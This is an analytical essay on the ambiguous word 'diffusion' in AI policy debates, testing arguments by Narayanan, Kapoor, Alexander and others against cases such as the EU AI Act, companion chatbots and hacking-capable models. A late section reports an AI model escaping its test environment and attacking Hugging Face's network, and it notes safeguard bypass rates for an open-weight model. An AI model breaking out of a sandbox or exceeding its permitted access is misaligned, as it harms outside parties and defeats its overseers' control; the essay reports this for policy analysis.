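Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was difficult. In the early days of the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and attackers briefly had the upper hand. They write that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, putting schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. They accept that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run. They also have little objection to voluntary testing before release,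 which could give defenders time to prepare, much like Toner's adaptation buffer.

The history of flaw-finding programs is encouraging for defenders such as Google, which has skilled staff and controls its own code, but less so for a rural hospital. An attacker can use AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it, while a hospital defending itself with AI has to buy the tool, learn to use it and fix what it finds without shutting down the wards. Narayanan and Kapoor insist elsewhere that access to AI is not the same as use, and this applies to defenders too. Slow integration therefore makes misuse more dangerous, even as it protects workers from sudden job losses.

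They come close to admitting this. Resilience, they write, needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government isn't known for doing these things well. Although they are two of the best-known advocates of slow diffusion, they urge governments to act quickly on misuse, warning that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

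This suggests that a delay of a few months is worth more than Kapoor and Narayanan allow, at least for software companies and others who can fix a flaw that quickly. It isn't enough to justify nonproliferation, because a hospital that needs three years to replace its old equipment would still be exposed for most of that time if a rule delayed attackers by four months.

### Risks at deployment

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the thesis. They argue that a long causal chain connects improvements in AI to effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it. They conclude that people and institutions can intervene at many points, and that "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development".

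Slow economic change doesn't imply that misuse will also come slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion and stress that deployment can be very fast. If risks arise at deployment, and deployment takes days, there is little time before they appear. Economic effects are slow because of what has to happen after deployment.

In cases of misuse, the attacker is often the one who deploys the system. The 2025 essay calls for defences at the places where "malicious actors actually deploy AI systems". In this sense, a criminal who downloads a model and uses it to attack a bank has deployed it, even without launching a product or having any customers.

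Suppose developers take two years to create an ability, companies need another year to build a product around it, and organisations need fifteen more to rebuild their work. The economic effect arrives after 18 years. If developers work twice as fast, it arrives after 17, a difference that hardly matters to anyone planning a law.

Suppose the same ability is useful for hacking. Developers take two years to create it, an open-weight model matches it six months later, and an attacker needs another month to prepare, so the attack comes after 31 months. Doubling the speed of development brings the attack forward to 19 months, which gives defenders a year less to prepare. The advice not to worry about the speed of development is therefore reasonable for jobs but poor for cyberattacks, unless the defences are already in place.

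The restatement is still useful for thinking about misuse, because it shows that governments can intervene after a developer has created a dangerous ability. For example, they could require banks to get a second signature on large transfers. The long chain shows where governments could act, but not how much time they have.

### Scott Alexander on the boldest adopters

Scott Alexander disputes the claim that AI is adopted slowly in high-stakes settings. He helped write AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he and his colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads.

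A hospital needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training to adopt a sepsis model, while a doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion can just open it. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He thinks people can fit AI into their work this easily because it is so general and in some ways so like a human assistant, unlike any earlier predictive tool.

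These user adoption figures show that patients can use AI even when their hospital is slow to buy it, which the original argument doesn't account for. But they don't measure whether hospitals have reorganized their work around AI, so they do little to weaken the prediction about the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that most tasks in high-risk professions are mundane, and that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing over their decisions. They prefer the American Medical Association's figure, which is that about 12% of doctors seek a second opinion from a chatbot. Neither side tries to reconcile the 12% with the 76%. The questions surely differed, since "clinical decisions" could include checking a dose.

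Alexander also doubts that hours of use measure importance. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that AI might have determined the US government's new tariff rates, because popular chatbots recommended the same odd formula when asked. The government denied it. If the story were true, an official could have got the formula in a single session too short to show up in any survey of working hours. The example is unproven, but Alexander's objection to treating light use as a sign of small effects is sound.

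His larger objection is that the spread of AI through the whole economy matters less than its use in AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using their own products. If they use AI to speed up AI research, he expects superintelligence to follow quickly. It could then help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they don't address his point about armed forces.

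Narayanan and Kapoor do respond to the argument about self-improvement. They think that the main limits on building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, in the need for real-world testing, organisational change and permission, and that an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. This is the central disagreement, and evidence about how slowly insurers and hospitals reorganise can't settle it, because Alexander's scenario needs only a handful of companies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.

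Alexander also objects to their case for resilience. He argues that spreading powerful AI widely would make it harder to respond quickly, just as a government could tighten sanctions on terrorist groups more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer him point by point, but their reply to Thompson partly answers him by arguing that a single chokepoint fails completely once someone finds a cheaper way to train models. Both points can be true, because central control makes it easier to respond while it lasts but leaves people unprepared when it breaks.

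### Steve Newman and other readers

Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* supports the view that the thesis is mainly about institutions. In his summary, diffusion means changes to processes, organisational structures, laws and norms. Narayanan and Kapoor read a draft and corrected several errors, so they presumably did not seriously disagree with that definition.

Newman reduces the thesis to a prediction that AI will not quickly become capable and general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep people supervising AI even when it is tempting to let it run by itself. He suggests that people who expect faster change could object that AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. They could also object that companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, might outcompete careful ones.

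The analogy with electricity is much weaker if AI can adapt to existing jobs. If an AI system could do a clerk's job without changes to how the work is organized, a firm would have much less to redesign, and electricity's forty years would be a poor guide to how long adoption would take. Narayanan and Kapoor report from their conversations with industry that AI tends to speed up parts of the work that weren't bottlenecks, while regulation and other outside constraints still hold the work up. The software company that He and colleagues followed is a partial counterexample, since its managers dealt with a bottleneck in reviewing within months by giving much of that work to AI too.

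In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also distance themselves from a prediction like the one Newman attributes to them. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they tell readers not to treat a disappointing new model as support for the thesis. This makes the thesis harder to test, because only evidence of rapid change in the outside world could refute it, not a laboratory breakthrough.

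A legal scholar writes in a Jotwell review that the normal-technology argument does not extend to laws about the present harms of generative AI, such as misinformation, deepfakes and job displacement. The reviewer is right about deepfakes, because a single malicious user is enough to cause harm. Job displacement fits the list poorly, because it is the harm that the thesis most clearly predicts will arrive slowly.

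In the 2026 post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critic suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, a wish the critic shares. The critic argues for urgent governance because superintelligent AI could be very different from earlier technologies. Surveys of current use can't resolve that concern, and Narayanan and Kapoor address it by disputing the idea of superintelligence itself.

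### Later statements

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people behind AI 2027. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor still expect economic growth to improve gradually from year to year, while the other three expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade.

Kapoor and Narayanan have updated their view of what AI agents can do. On 22 May 2026, the day after the reply to Thompson, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They complained that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they also wrote of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. A year earlier, they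 had described AI's unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents.

If that barrier keeps falling, the thesis depends more on how slowly organisations change. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor announced an in-depth analysis of the speed of diffusion and said their existing remarks were far from complete. Their reply to Thompson, eight months later, bases its argument about jobs on diffusion but gives no new measurements of it.

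## How arguments shift from one meaning to another

Narayanan and Kapoor separate their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. Other writers can easily conflate the two, because they can change the meaning of "diffusion" halfway through an argument without noticing.

Logicians call this fault equivocation. The middle term, which should connect an argument's two premises, means something different in each. For example, "rivers have banks" and "banks lend money" don't imply that rivers have something that lends money. The error is easy to see because the two meanings of "banks" are unrelated. The three meanings of "diffusion" are much closer, so evidence about one often looks like evidence about another.

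Take this argument about misuse:

1. AI diffuses slowly.
2. Misuse becomes a serious threat only once AI diffuses.
3. So serious misuse is a long way off.

| If "diffuses" refers to | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User adoption | Doubtful: 62% of US adults used generative AI in May 2026 | False: one attacker is enough |
| Capability spread | False: on most estimates, open-weight models trail by three to eight months | True |
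| Institutional integration | Largely true, with software as the main exception | False: an attacker has no organisation to rebuild |

No row makes both premises true. The argument sounds convincing because a reader can take "diffusion" to mean integration in the first premise and capability spread in the second.

### The substitution test

A reader can find the fault by replacing "diffusion" in each sentence with the specific process that the sentence's evidence measures, then checking whether the conclusion still follows. In the example, the premises become "organisations are slow to rebuild their work around AI" and "misuse becomes a serious threat only once more actors can run a capable model". Together, these premises don't support any conclusion about the timing of misuse.

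An argument can mention two processes and still be sound if a further premise connects them, but the connection usually works in only one direction. Firms can't rebuild their work around a model they can't obtain, so if capabilities spread slowly, firms will also reorganise slowly. But firms may still reorganise slowly when capabilities spread quickly, because they need time to change how they work after they obtain a model.

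The test can't show whether a premise is true. Also, a writer who uses "diffusion" in one sense in one argument and in another sense in a separate argument hasn't made a mistake.

### Slow integration and preparing for misuse

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made "diffusion" a common word in debates about AI and national power. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor name him as an influence on their framework. Ding studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leading countries of past industrial revolutions were those that "diffused and adopted" such technologies across their entire economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions.

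For Ding, diffusion happens inside a country, as its firms and workers take up a technology. His usage includes user adoption by firms, but it is closest to institutional integration because he is interested in growth across a whole economy and in the education and training behind it. In testimony to the US Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023) drew on his article about a "diffusion deficit" in China. He argued that if a country invents well but spreads its inventions badly, counting its inventions gives a misleading picture of its prospects for growth.

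It would be easy to turn this into reassurance about security. The following argument is constructed, and Ding does not make it:

1. China diffuses new technologies slowly.
2. Chinese AI endangers other countries only as China diffuses it.
3. So other countries have years to prepare for attacks that use Chinese AI.

Once "diffusion" is replaced with its meaning, the first premise is about how Chinese firms change their work, but an attack requires only that somebody can run a Chinese model. According to public reports, an attacker used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks, and this did not depend on Chinese factories using the model too.

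Ding ruled out this reading at the start of his testimony, telling the senators that his remarks concerned economic competition and had "less bearing on other channels" through which AI could affect national security. He had made much the same reservation to a congressional commission that February, adding that a focus on innovation might be right for other questions, such as a country's scientific prestige. A Chinese diffusion deficit does mean that China may take a long time to turn good AI into faster growth, so its economic rivals have longer to respond.

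Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that "risks are realized when AI is deployed" comes closer to the shift, if a reader takes "deployed" to mean "diffused through the economy". But they did not write "diffused", and in the same guide they give a reason for optimism about safety that doesn't depend on slow diffusion. They think, perhaps too optimistically, that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment (making its goals match ours), and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". For misuse, their statement about deployment supports only the conclusion that defenders can still act after a model's release, however little time they have.

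### Rapid capability spread and rapid economic change

The opposite shift starts from how fast models become available and ends with a forecast about the economy. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the countries that backed the summit's declaration also took note of a "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI" (News On AIR, 2026). BABL AI's *New Delhi Declaration Unites 89 Countries Behind Global Vision* says the charter aims to promote affordable access to foundational AI resources, so "diffusion" here means capability spread.

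Suppose a finance minister came home from New Delhi and argued as follows. This example is also constructed:

1. The charter will help AI diffuse quickly to poorer countries.
2. Economies grow as AI diffuses through them.
3. So poorer countries will soon see faster growth.

The first premise is about access, and the second is about firms and public services changing how they work. A hospital in a poor country can download an open-weight model on the day of its release, just as one in a rich country can, but it then faces the same slow work of reorganisation as any other hospital. Ding's history of industrial revolutions gives reason to doubt that the growth will follow automatically.

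This mistake does not appear in the declaration itself. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) quotes a passage that describes something as "critical to enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". Something critical is necessary but may not be sufficient. The passage also lists developing, adopting and deploying AI separately, whereas the word "diffusion" would have merged them. The minister could soundly argue that affordable access removes one obstacle, so that countries with skilled staff and usable data can start sooner.

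Legislators in rich countries could make the same error about jobs. If open-weight models match the frontier within months, legislators might conclude that mass unemployment is also only months away and that Congress needs emergency labour laws. That would follow only if firms could reorganise almost as fast as they can download a model. The software industry comes closest, but Demirer and colleagues found that even there, finished releases have risen far less than the amount of code. Most other industries have more to rebuild.

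### Record adoption and transformed institutions

Surveys of American doctors are a better test of the claim that AI has already changed everything than the usual evidence, ChatGPT's first 100 million users. This is because the surveys cover one profession over several years and include questions about particular tasks.

The American Medical Association's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025) compares surveys from August 2023 and November 2024. The association reported that the share of doctors using at least one of 15 listed AI applications rose from 38% to 66%. It called the fall in the number of non-users "unusually fast for healthcare technology adoption".

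The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 doctors answered in January and early February, has a headline figure of 81%. The detailed findings define this as "any awareness or use of AI". It combines the 72% of doctors who named an application they used with the 9% who were uncertain which ones their practice offered. In its summary, however, the association writes that over 80% "currently use AI in a professional context", and in a press release it said that 81% "use AI in their practices". Here the wording does shift from awareness or use to use alone.

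The association's 2026 report also divides the earlier 66% into 48% who named an application and 18% who were uncertain. So apparently just under half of doctors were using AI in 2024, although Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the "majority" figure while criticising how people interpret it.

| Doctors who said they | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used at least one named AI application in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
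| Were uncertain which applications their practice offered | Not asked | 18% | 9% |
| Used AI to summarise research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Used AI for "assistive diagnosis" | 11% | 12% | 17% |

Even on the stricter count, doctors' use of AI nearly doubled in two and a half years, but the surveys can't show that AI has already transformed American hospitals. A hypothetical argument could reach that conclusion by claiming that doctors are adopting AI at record speed and that adoption transforms institutions. But the association cautions that doctors' answers do "not independently verify organizational deployment". A doctor can ask a chatbot to summarise the latest research without her hospital changing any procedures.

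The answers about training also suggest that institutions still have more to do. Although 73% of doctors had received some training in AI, only 11% of those (about 8% of all doctors) had received "a lot".

Counting users can also understate integration. A hospital may use a predictive model for its sepsis alerts while some of its doctors don't think of the alerts as AI or don't know where they come from. Some of the doctors who were uncertain what their practice offered may be in this position.

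A legislator can still conclude from the 72% that rules about what individual doctors may do with AI, such as whether they may paste a patient's notes into a public chatbot, would apply to most of the profession today. The legislator needs evidence from hospitals to judge whether hospitals depend on AI.

### Use in a profession and delegated decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people cite surveys like these to show that professionals are rapidly adopting AI "in risky ways". They don't name anyone, but a constructed version of the argument would be that four in five doctors use AI, doctors diagnose patients, and so AI now diagnoses most patients. The word that shifts meaning here is "use", but substitution works just as well. Replacing "use AI" with the most common task in the survey turns the first premise into "39% of doctors use AI to summarise research and standards of care",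 which doesn't imply that doctors let AI make their diagnoses.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that only 11% and then 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion, but this depends on how they read the survey. The association's label is only "assistive diagnosis", which a doctor might reasonably tick for software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray.

They also defend the practice, arguing that even unreliable AI is very helpful for detecting errors. This argument is persuasive when a doctor reaches her own diagnosis first and treats disagreement as a reason to look again. It is less persuasive when she asks the AI first and investigates only if the answer looks odd, because she has then left much more of the decision to the AI. A survey of assistive diagnosis would count both doctors the same way.

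The 2026 figure of 17% makes this use harder to dismiss. The share rose by one point between the first two surveys, then by five points over a similar period. Most of that five-point rise could reflect more doctors using AI for anything. Among doctors who named at least one application, about a quarter used AI for diagnosis in each year (12 out of 48 in 2024 and 17 out of 72 in 2026). The comparison is rough because in 2026 the association added two applications to its list and began including partly completed questionnaires.

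Doctors' forecasts are an even worse guide to delegation. In November 2024, 51% of respondents said they already used AI for diagnosis or planned to within a year. Fourteen months later, 17% were using it for diagnosis. The two questions may have gone to different mixes of doctors, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The 2026 survey gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that malpractice liability discourages doctors from using AI. The American Medical Association asked doctors to rank regulatory changes by how much they would increase trust in AI and the likelihood of adopting it, and clear liability rules came first. Doctors might rely on AI more if legislators settled who pays for its mistakes. Whether they relied on it more or less would presumably depend on whether the rules made doctors or developers pay.

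The survey shows that about one doctor in six was using AI to help with diagnosis by early 2026. That is enough reason for a medical regulator to start asking how those doctors divide the work with AI, but it doesn't show that any of them have stopped deciding for themselves.

### "Diffusion" in official documents

The US government has added to the confusion. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an export-control rule often called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau wrote that it wanted "to regulate the global diffusion of the most advanced" AI models and of large clusters of chips. Here "diffusion" means the spread of capabilities across borders, whereas Ding writes about diffusion within an economy.

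The AI Diffusion Rule tightened controls on exports of advanced chips and limited how much computing power many countries could import. It also introduced a control on model weights, but only for certain advanced closed models. It therefore did not cover open-weight release, which spreads a capability furthest.

In the summary of the same rule, the bureau promised to encourage the "responsible diffusion and use of AI", which treats diffusion as something to promote. The Bureau of Industry and Security's web guidance, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), repeats that phrase but also warns of "unchecked proliferation". These statements are compatible if the government wanted only trusted buyers to have the technology. But someone who knew only the rule's title could not tell whether the rule was meant to increase diffusion or limit it. *U.S. Department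 of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, avoids this ambiguity by describing the rule as a framework to control "global proliferation".

The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with it. On 13 May 2025, officials objected in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". They told enforcement staff to ignore it. A year later, GAO pointed out that the rule was still legally in effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights, only on 19 November 2026.

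The US government that repealed the "diffusion rule" favours diffusion in the sense of foreign customers using American products, but not in the sense of capability spreading to China. A newspaper reader might infer from the repeal that it favours both. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, officials said they were committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. But Morrison Foerster explain that the rule which repealed the old framework also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that they will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China.

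The New Delhi charter uses "diffusion" approvingly to mean the kind of wider access that the American framework restricted. Other initiatives from the same summit concern use and integration. BABL AI mentions a platform for "equitable adoption" and a scheme to scale up successful applications across countries. A government could follow Ding's advice at home, restrict chip exports to its rivals and support adoption in poorer countries without contradicting itself, but if it called all three "diffusion policy", few people could tell what it was doing.

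### Arguing for delay without diffusion

Some legal scholars give reasons for legislators to wait that don't depend on how fast AI spreads. Dickinson and Frazier never use the word "diffusion" in their September 2025 essay, so there is nothing to replace in the substitution test. They argue from the harm that mistaken laws can do. California's furniture flammability rule, for example, became in effect a national standard, and people understood only later that it had spread potentially toxic flame retardants through American homes.

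If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want three safeguards:

- A *sunset clause* makes a law expire unless legislators renew it on the evidence.
- A *sunrise clause* delays a law until, for example, an agency has the expertise to enforce it.
- A *retrospective review* checks whether the law reduced the harm it was aimed at.

They would rather leave most problems to the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case. A company that keeps publishing statements it knows to be false and damaging can be liable for defamation, whether a person or a language model wrote them.

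Dickinson's argument in *Law Proofing the Future* explicitly does not depend on speed: "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". He argues that legislators can't gather the scattered, changing knowledge that detailed rules would require, and that large technology companies are well placed to shape those rules in their own favour. Agencies then struggle to update the rules because the procedures for doing so are so burdensome.

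The argument doesn't rely on an ambiguous word, but it still needs a premise about time. Waiting is better only if a hasty law is expected to do more damage than the harms that occur in the meantime. The size of those harms depends on each one's limiting process. Dickinson and Frazier use AI companions as an example of a technology that legislators should leave alone long enough to learn from. But people already use companion chatbots, so some may be hurt while courts and legislators learn.

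The common law also works better against some defendants than others. A family can sue the company behind a chatbot, but a bank that loses money to an anonymous attacker using a downloaded model may have nobody to sue except the model's developer, who may be in another country and may have broken no duty that a court recognises. Dickinson and Frazier accept "targeted, temporary statutes" where truly novel, systemic risks emerge. Someone who thinks freely available hacking models already pose such a risk could agree with nearly everything else in their essay and still want a law this year.

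## When slow diffusion does give law time

Whether it is better to pass a law this year or in five years depends on how long the harm will take to arrive and how long the law will take to write and bring into force. We can compare these two times with a simple condition that doesn't use the word "diffusion".

### The timing condition

Law is in time for a harm if

S + L ≤ A + D

where S is the date on which legislators start work on the problem, L is the legal lead time counted from that date, A is the date on which the capability appears, and D is the lag of the limiting process. The left side is the date on which an enforceable rule takes effect, and the right side is the earliest date on which the harm can occur.

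The latest safe starting date is therefore A + D − L. Suppose a capability appears in 2026, the harm follows fifteen years later, and a law takes five years. Legislators can start as late as 2036. If the harm instead follows after six months and a law takes a year, they have to start six months before the capability exists, which is possible only if somebody has forecast it.

Many harms occur only after several processes have happened in sequence, so their lags add up. If developers need a year to build a product for insurers and an insurer needs four more to reorganise around it, D is five years. D is shorter if the insurer can start reorganising before the product is finished.

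Other harms can arrive by more than one route, and D is then the time the fastest route takes. Suppose a criminal could either wait five months for an open-weight model and spend one more preparing an attack, or pay for a closed model today and spend two months getting around its safeguards. D is two months, and a ban on open-weight models would not change it. If the developer of the closed model improved its safeguards until nobody could get around them, D would rise to six months.

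The condition concerns whether a law is in place by the first serious case of a harm. A later law can still protect people who would have been harmed after it took effect, and a law that is in place in time can fail because it regulates the wrong people.

### Hiring and credit in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk and requires providers of those systems to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These uses include employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An automated decision can harm a job or loan applicant only once an employer or bank acts on it, so institutional integration limits how quickly such harm can spread.

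The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU gave final approval to postponing them on 29 June 2026, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The rules for AI used in hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as lifts or medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

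The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in producing technical standards for compliance and in setting up the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The legal lead time for hiring and credit, counted from the Commission's proposal, has grown from about five years and three months to six years and seven months.

Whether that is in time depends on which technology the employer or bank uses. Many institutions had built older statistical systems into their decisions before the Commission proposed the law. For those systems, A + D is well in the past, so the law is late whenever it takes effect. Since 2018, though, EU data protection law has given applicants some protection through a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine.

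For systems based on generative AI, a reasonable starting date is ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The original deadline would have been in time if integration took at least three years and eight months, but the new one will be in time only if it takes at least five years. No survey measures this lag for European employers, so it can only be estimated. Three years after ChatGPT's release, about 18% of American firms used AI in any business function, mostly to help staff with tasks. If European firms are similar, the rules will probably come too late for applicants to the employers that adopt earliest, but in time for applicants to most others. Slow diffusion does give law time in this case, though the postponement has used up sixteen months of it.

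### Companion chatbots

With companion chatbots, a person only has to start using the product heavily. Character.AI, one of the best-known services, opened to the public in September 2022 and released a phone app in May 2023. If we estimate that mass use began with the app, the first widely reported lawsuit over a death came about 17 months later, and the first state law aimed at companion chatbots came about two and a half years later.

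The lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was filed in Florida in October 2024. The plaintiff alleges that her 14-year-old son began using Character.AI in April 2023 and became dependent on it before he died by suicide in February 2024. If the allegation is right, serious harm occurred within 17 months of the service's opening and ten months after the boy first used it. The true lag may be shorter, because other cases may never have reached a court.

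New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a person and to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. Both took effect more than 20 months after the boy's death.

California's legislators were late mainly because they started late, not because they were slow once they began. A senator introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and the law took effect about eleven months later. To have it in force by February 2024, legislators would have had to start in March 2023, when Character.AI was six months old and few people had heard of it.

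A regulator with existing powers can act much sooner. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, another companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. A general privacy law already applied, so the authority's lead time was the time it took to investigate and issue an order. The order also shows that the risk was foreseeable at about the time California would have had to begin.

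Lawsuits don't need a new statute either, but a family can usually sue only after someone has been hurt. A judgment or settlement may then make other companies more careful, though it comes too late to protect the first victims.

### AI that can find and exploit software flaws

The third case depends on capability spread. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic considered it the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help, and gave it only to selected defenders.

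| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's two most advanced models | 12 June | 66 |
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 70 |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back its weights | 14 August | 129 |
| Weights of GLM-5.3 become public | about 28 August (estimate) | 143 |
| CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 | 17 September | 163 |
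| Anthropic's researchers write that comparable models have arrived | 29 September | 175 |

The release date for the weights is an estimate because Axios reported on 14 August only that Z.ai would delay them for two weeks. By that estimate, D was a little under five months.

The comparison with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. If the six- or seven-month lag Barry measured is closer to the truth, a model that really equaled Mythos Preview was not due until October or November.

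The lag also depends on the skill. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports two evaluations in which GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, but CAISI judged it significantly less capable overall than the strongest closed models. Defenders may have had less time than the table suggests to prepare for models that can find flaws, as distinct from models that can turn them into working attacks.

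American officials acted within that time. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far. Because the framework is voluntary, it is not an enforceable rule, and the legal lead time has not ended.

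The Commerce Department's order of 12 June was enforceable. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were restored on 1 July. Officials already had this power, so the lead time was very short. They acted about eleven weeks before the estimated release of GLM-5.3's weights, which was early enough to meet the condition. But the order applied to an American company, and Z.ai was still free to publish the weights.

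The order might have had an indirect effect if Chinese developers rely on copying the outputs of American models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But a restriction lasting less than three weeks could hardly have delayed GLM-5.3 much.

An ordinary statute had almost no chance of helping in time. To have a law in force by 28 August 2026 with California's eleven-month lead time, legislators would have had to start in late September 2025, more than six months before Anthropic announced the capability. The law would also have had to be useful, for example by requiring hospitals and utilities to fix known flaws quickly, and those organizations would have needed more time to comply.

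Anthropic made better use of the interval than any government did. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though these still had to be patched. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October as when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, and notes reports that emergency responders were strained. Lambert adds that this could be a sign of the system working, as people put more effort into patching.

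The same calculation has to be redone for each new ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. If open-weight models gain the same ability four to seven months after the 1 December announcement, defenders have until between April and July 2027. This estimate is generous because both models existed before AISI published the result.

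### Harm before any diffusion

In all three cases, something had to spread before the harm could occur. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI model left its test environment and attacked the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an intrusion into a third party's network, while The Decoder describes an attempt that Hugging Face fended off with real effort. Both accounts can be true if the model got in before the company stopped it. Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed that their models had also entered real outside systems during tests.

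None of these incidents required a customer, a second developer or an organisation that had rebuilt its work around AI, and D was zero for all three meanings of diffusion. The incidents are counterexamples to the premise that AI causes harm only as it diffuses, although the damage reported so far has been small compared with what critics of that premise fear.

When D is zero, the condition becomes S + L ≤ A, so a rule has to be in force before the capability appears. A rule about one ability is unlikely to be ready in time, because legislators would have to predict which ability would appear and when. A general duty to isolate test systems from the internet could be in force years in advance, since it does not depend on what the next model can do. Negligence law may already let a victim sue a careless developer, but it provides compensation only after the damage is done.

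### Regulation as a brake

Slow integration may not give law ample time. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute that regulation is one of the reasons integration is slow. Legislators who see slow adoption and conclude that they can do without rules may therefore remove part of what made it slow.

Suppose integration takes ten years, three of them because of regulation. With the EU's lead time of about 6.6 years, legislators can wait 3.4 years before starting. If they first repeal the rules that caused the delay, integration takes seven years and they can wait about five months.

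The objection is strongest against people who want to repeal existing law or stop states from passing new laws. It is weaker against people who only want to postpone a new AI statute, because malpractice liability, medical-device rules and discrimination law still apply in the meantime. An insurer would also have to clean up its data and redesign its workflow under any set of laws.

The EU's postponement falls between repeal and delay. Companies had expected the high-risk rules since 2024, and some had presumably held back products because of them. Clancy (2026) reports banks' understandable relief in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. The postponement doesn't weaken the argument if a bank uses the extra time to prepare for the rules, but it shortens D if the bank uses that time to introduce automated credit decisions before the rules apply.

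### Fast sectors behind a slow average

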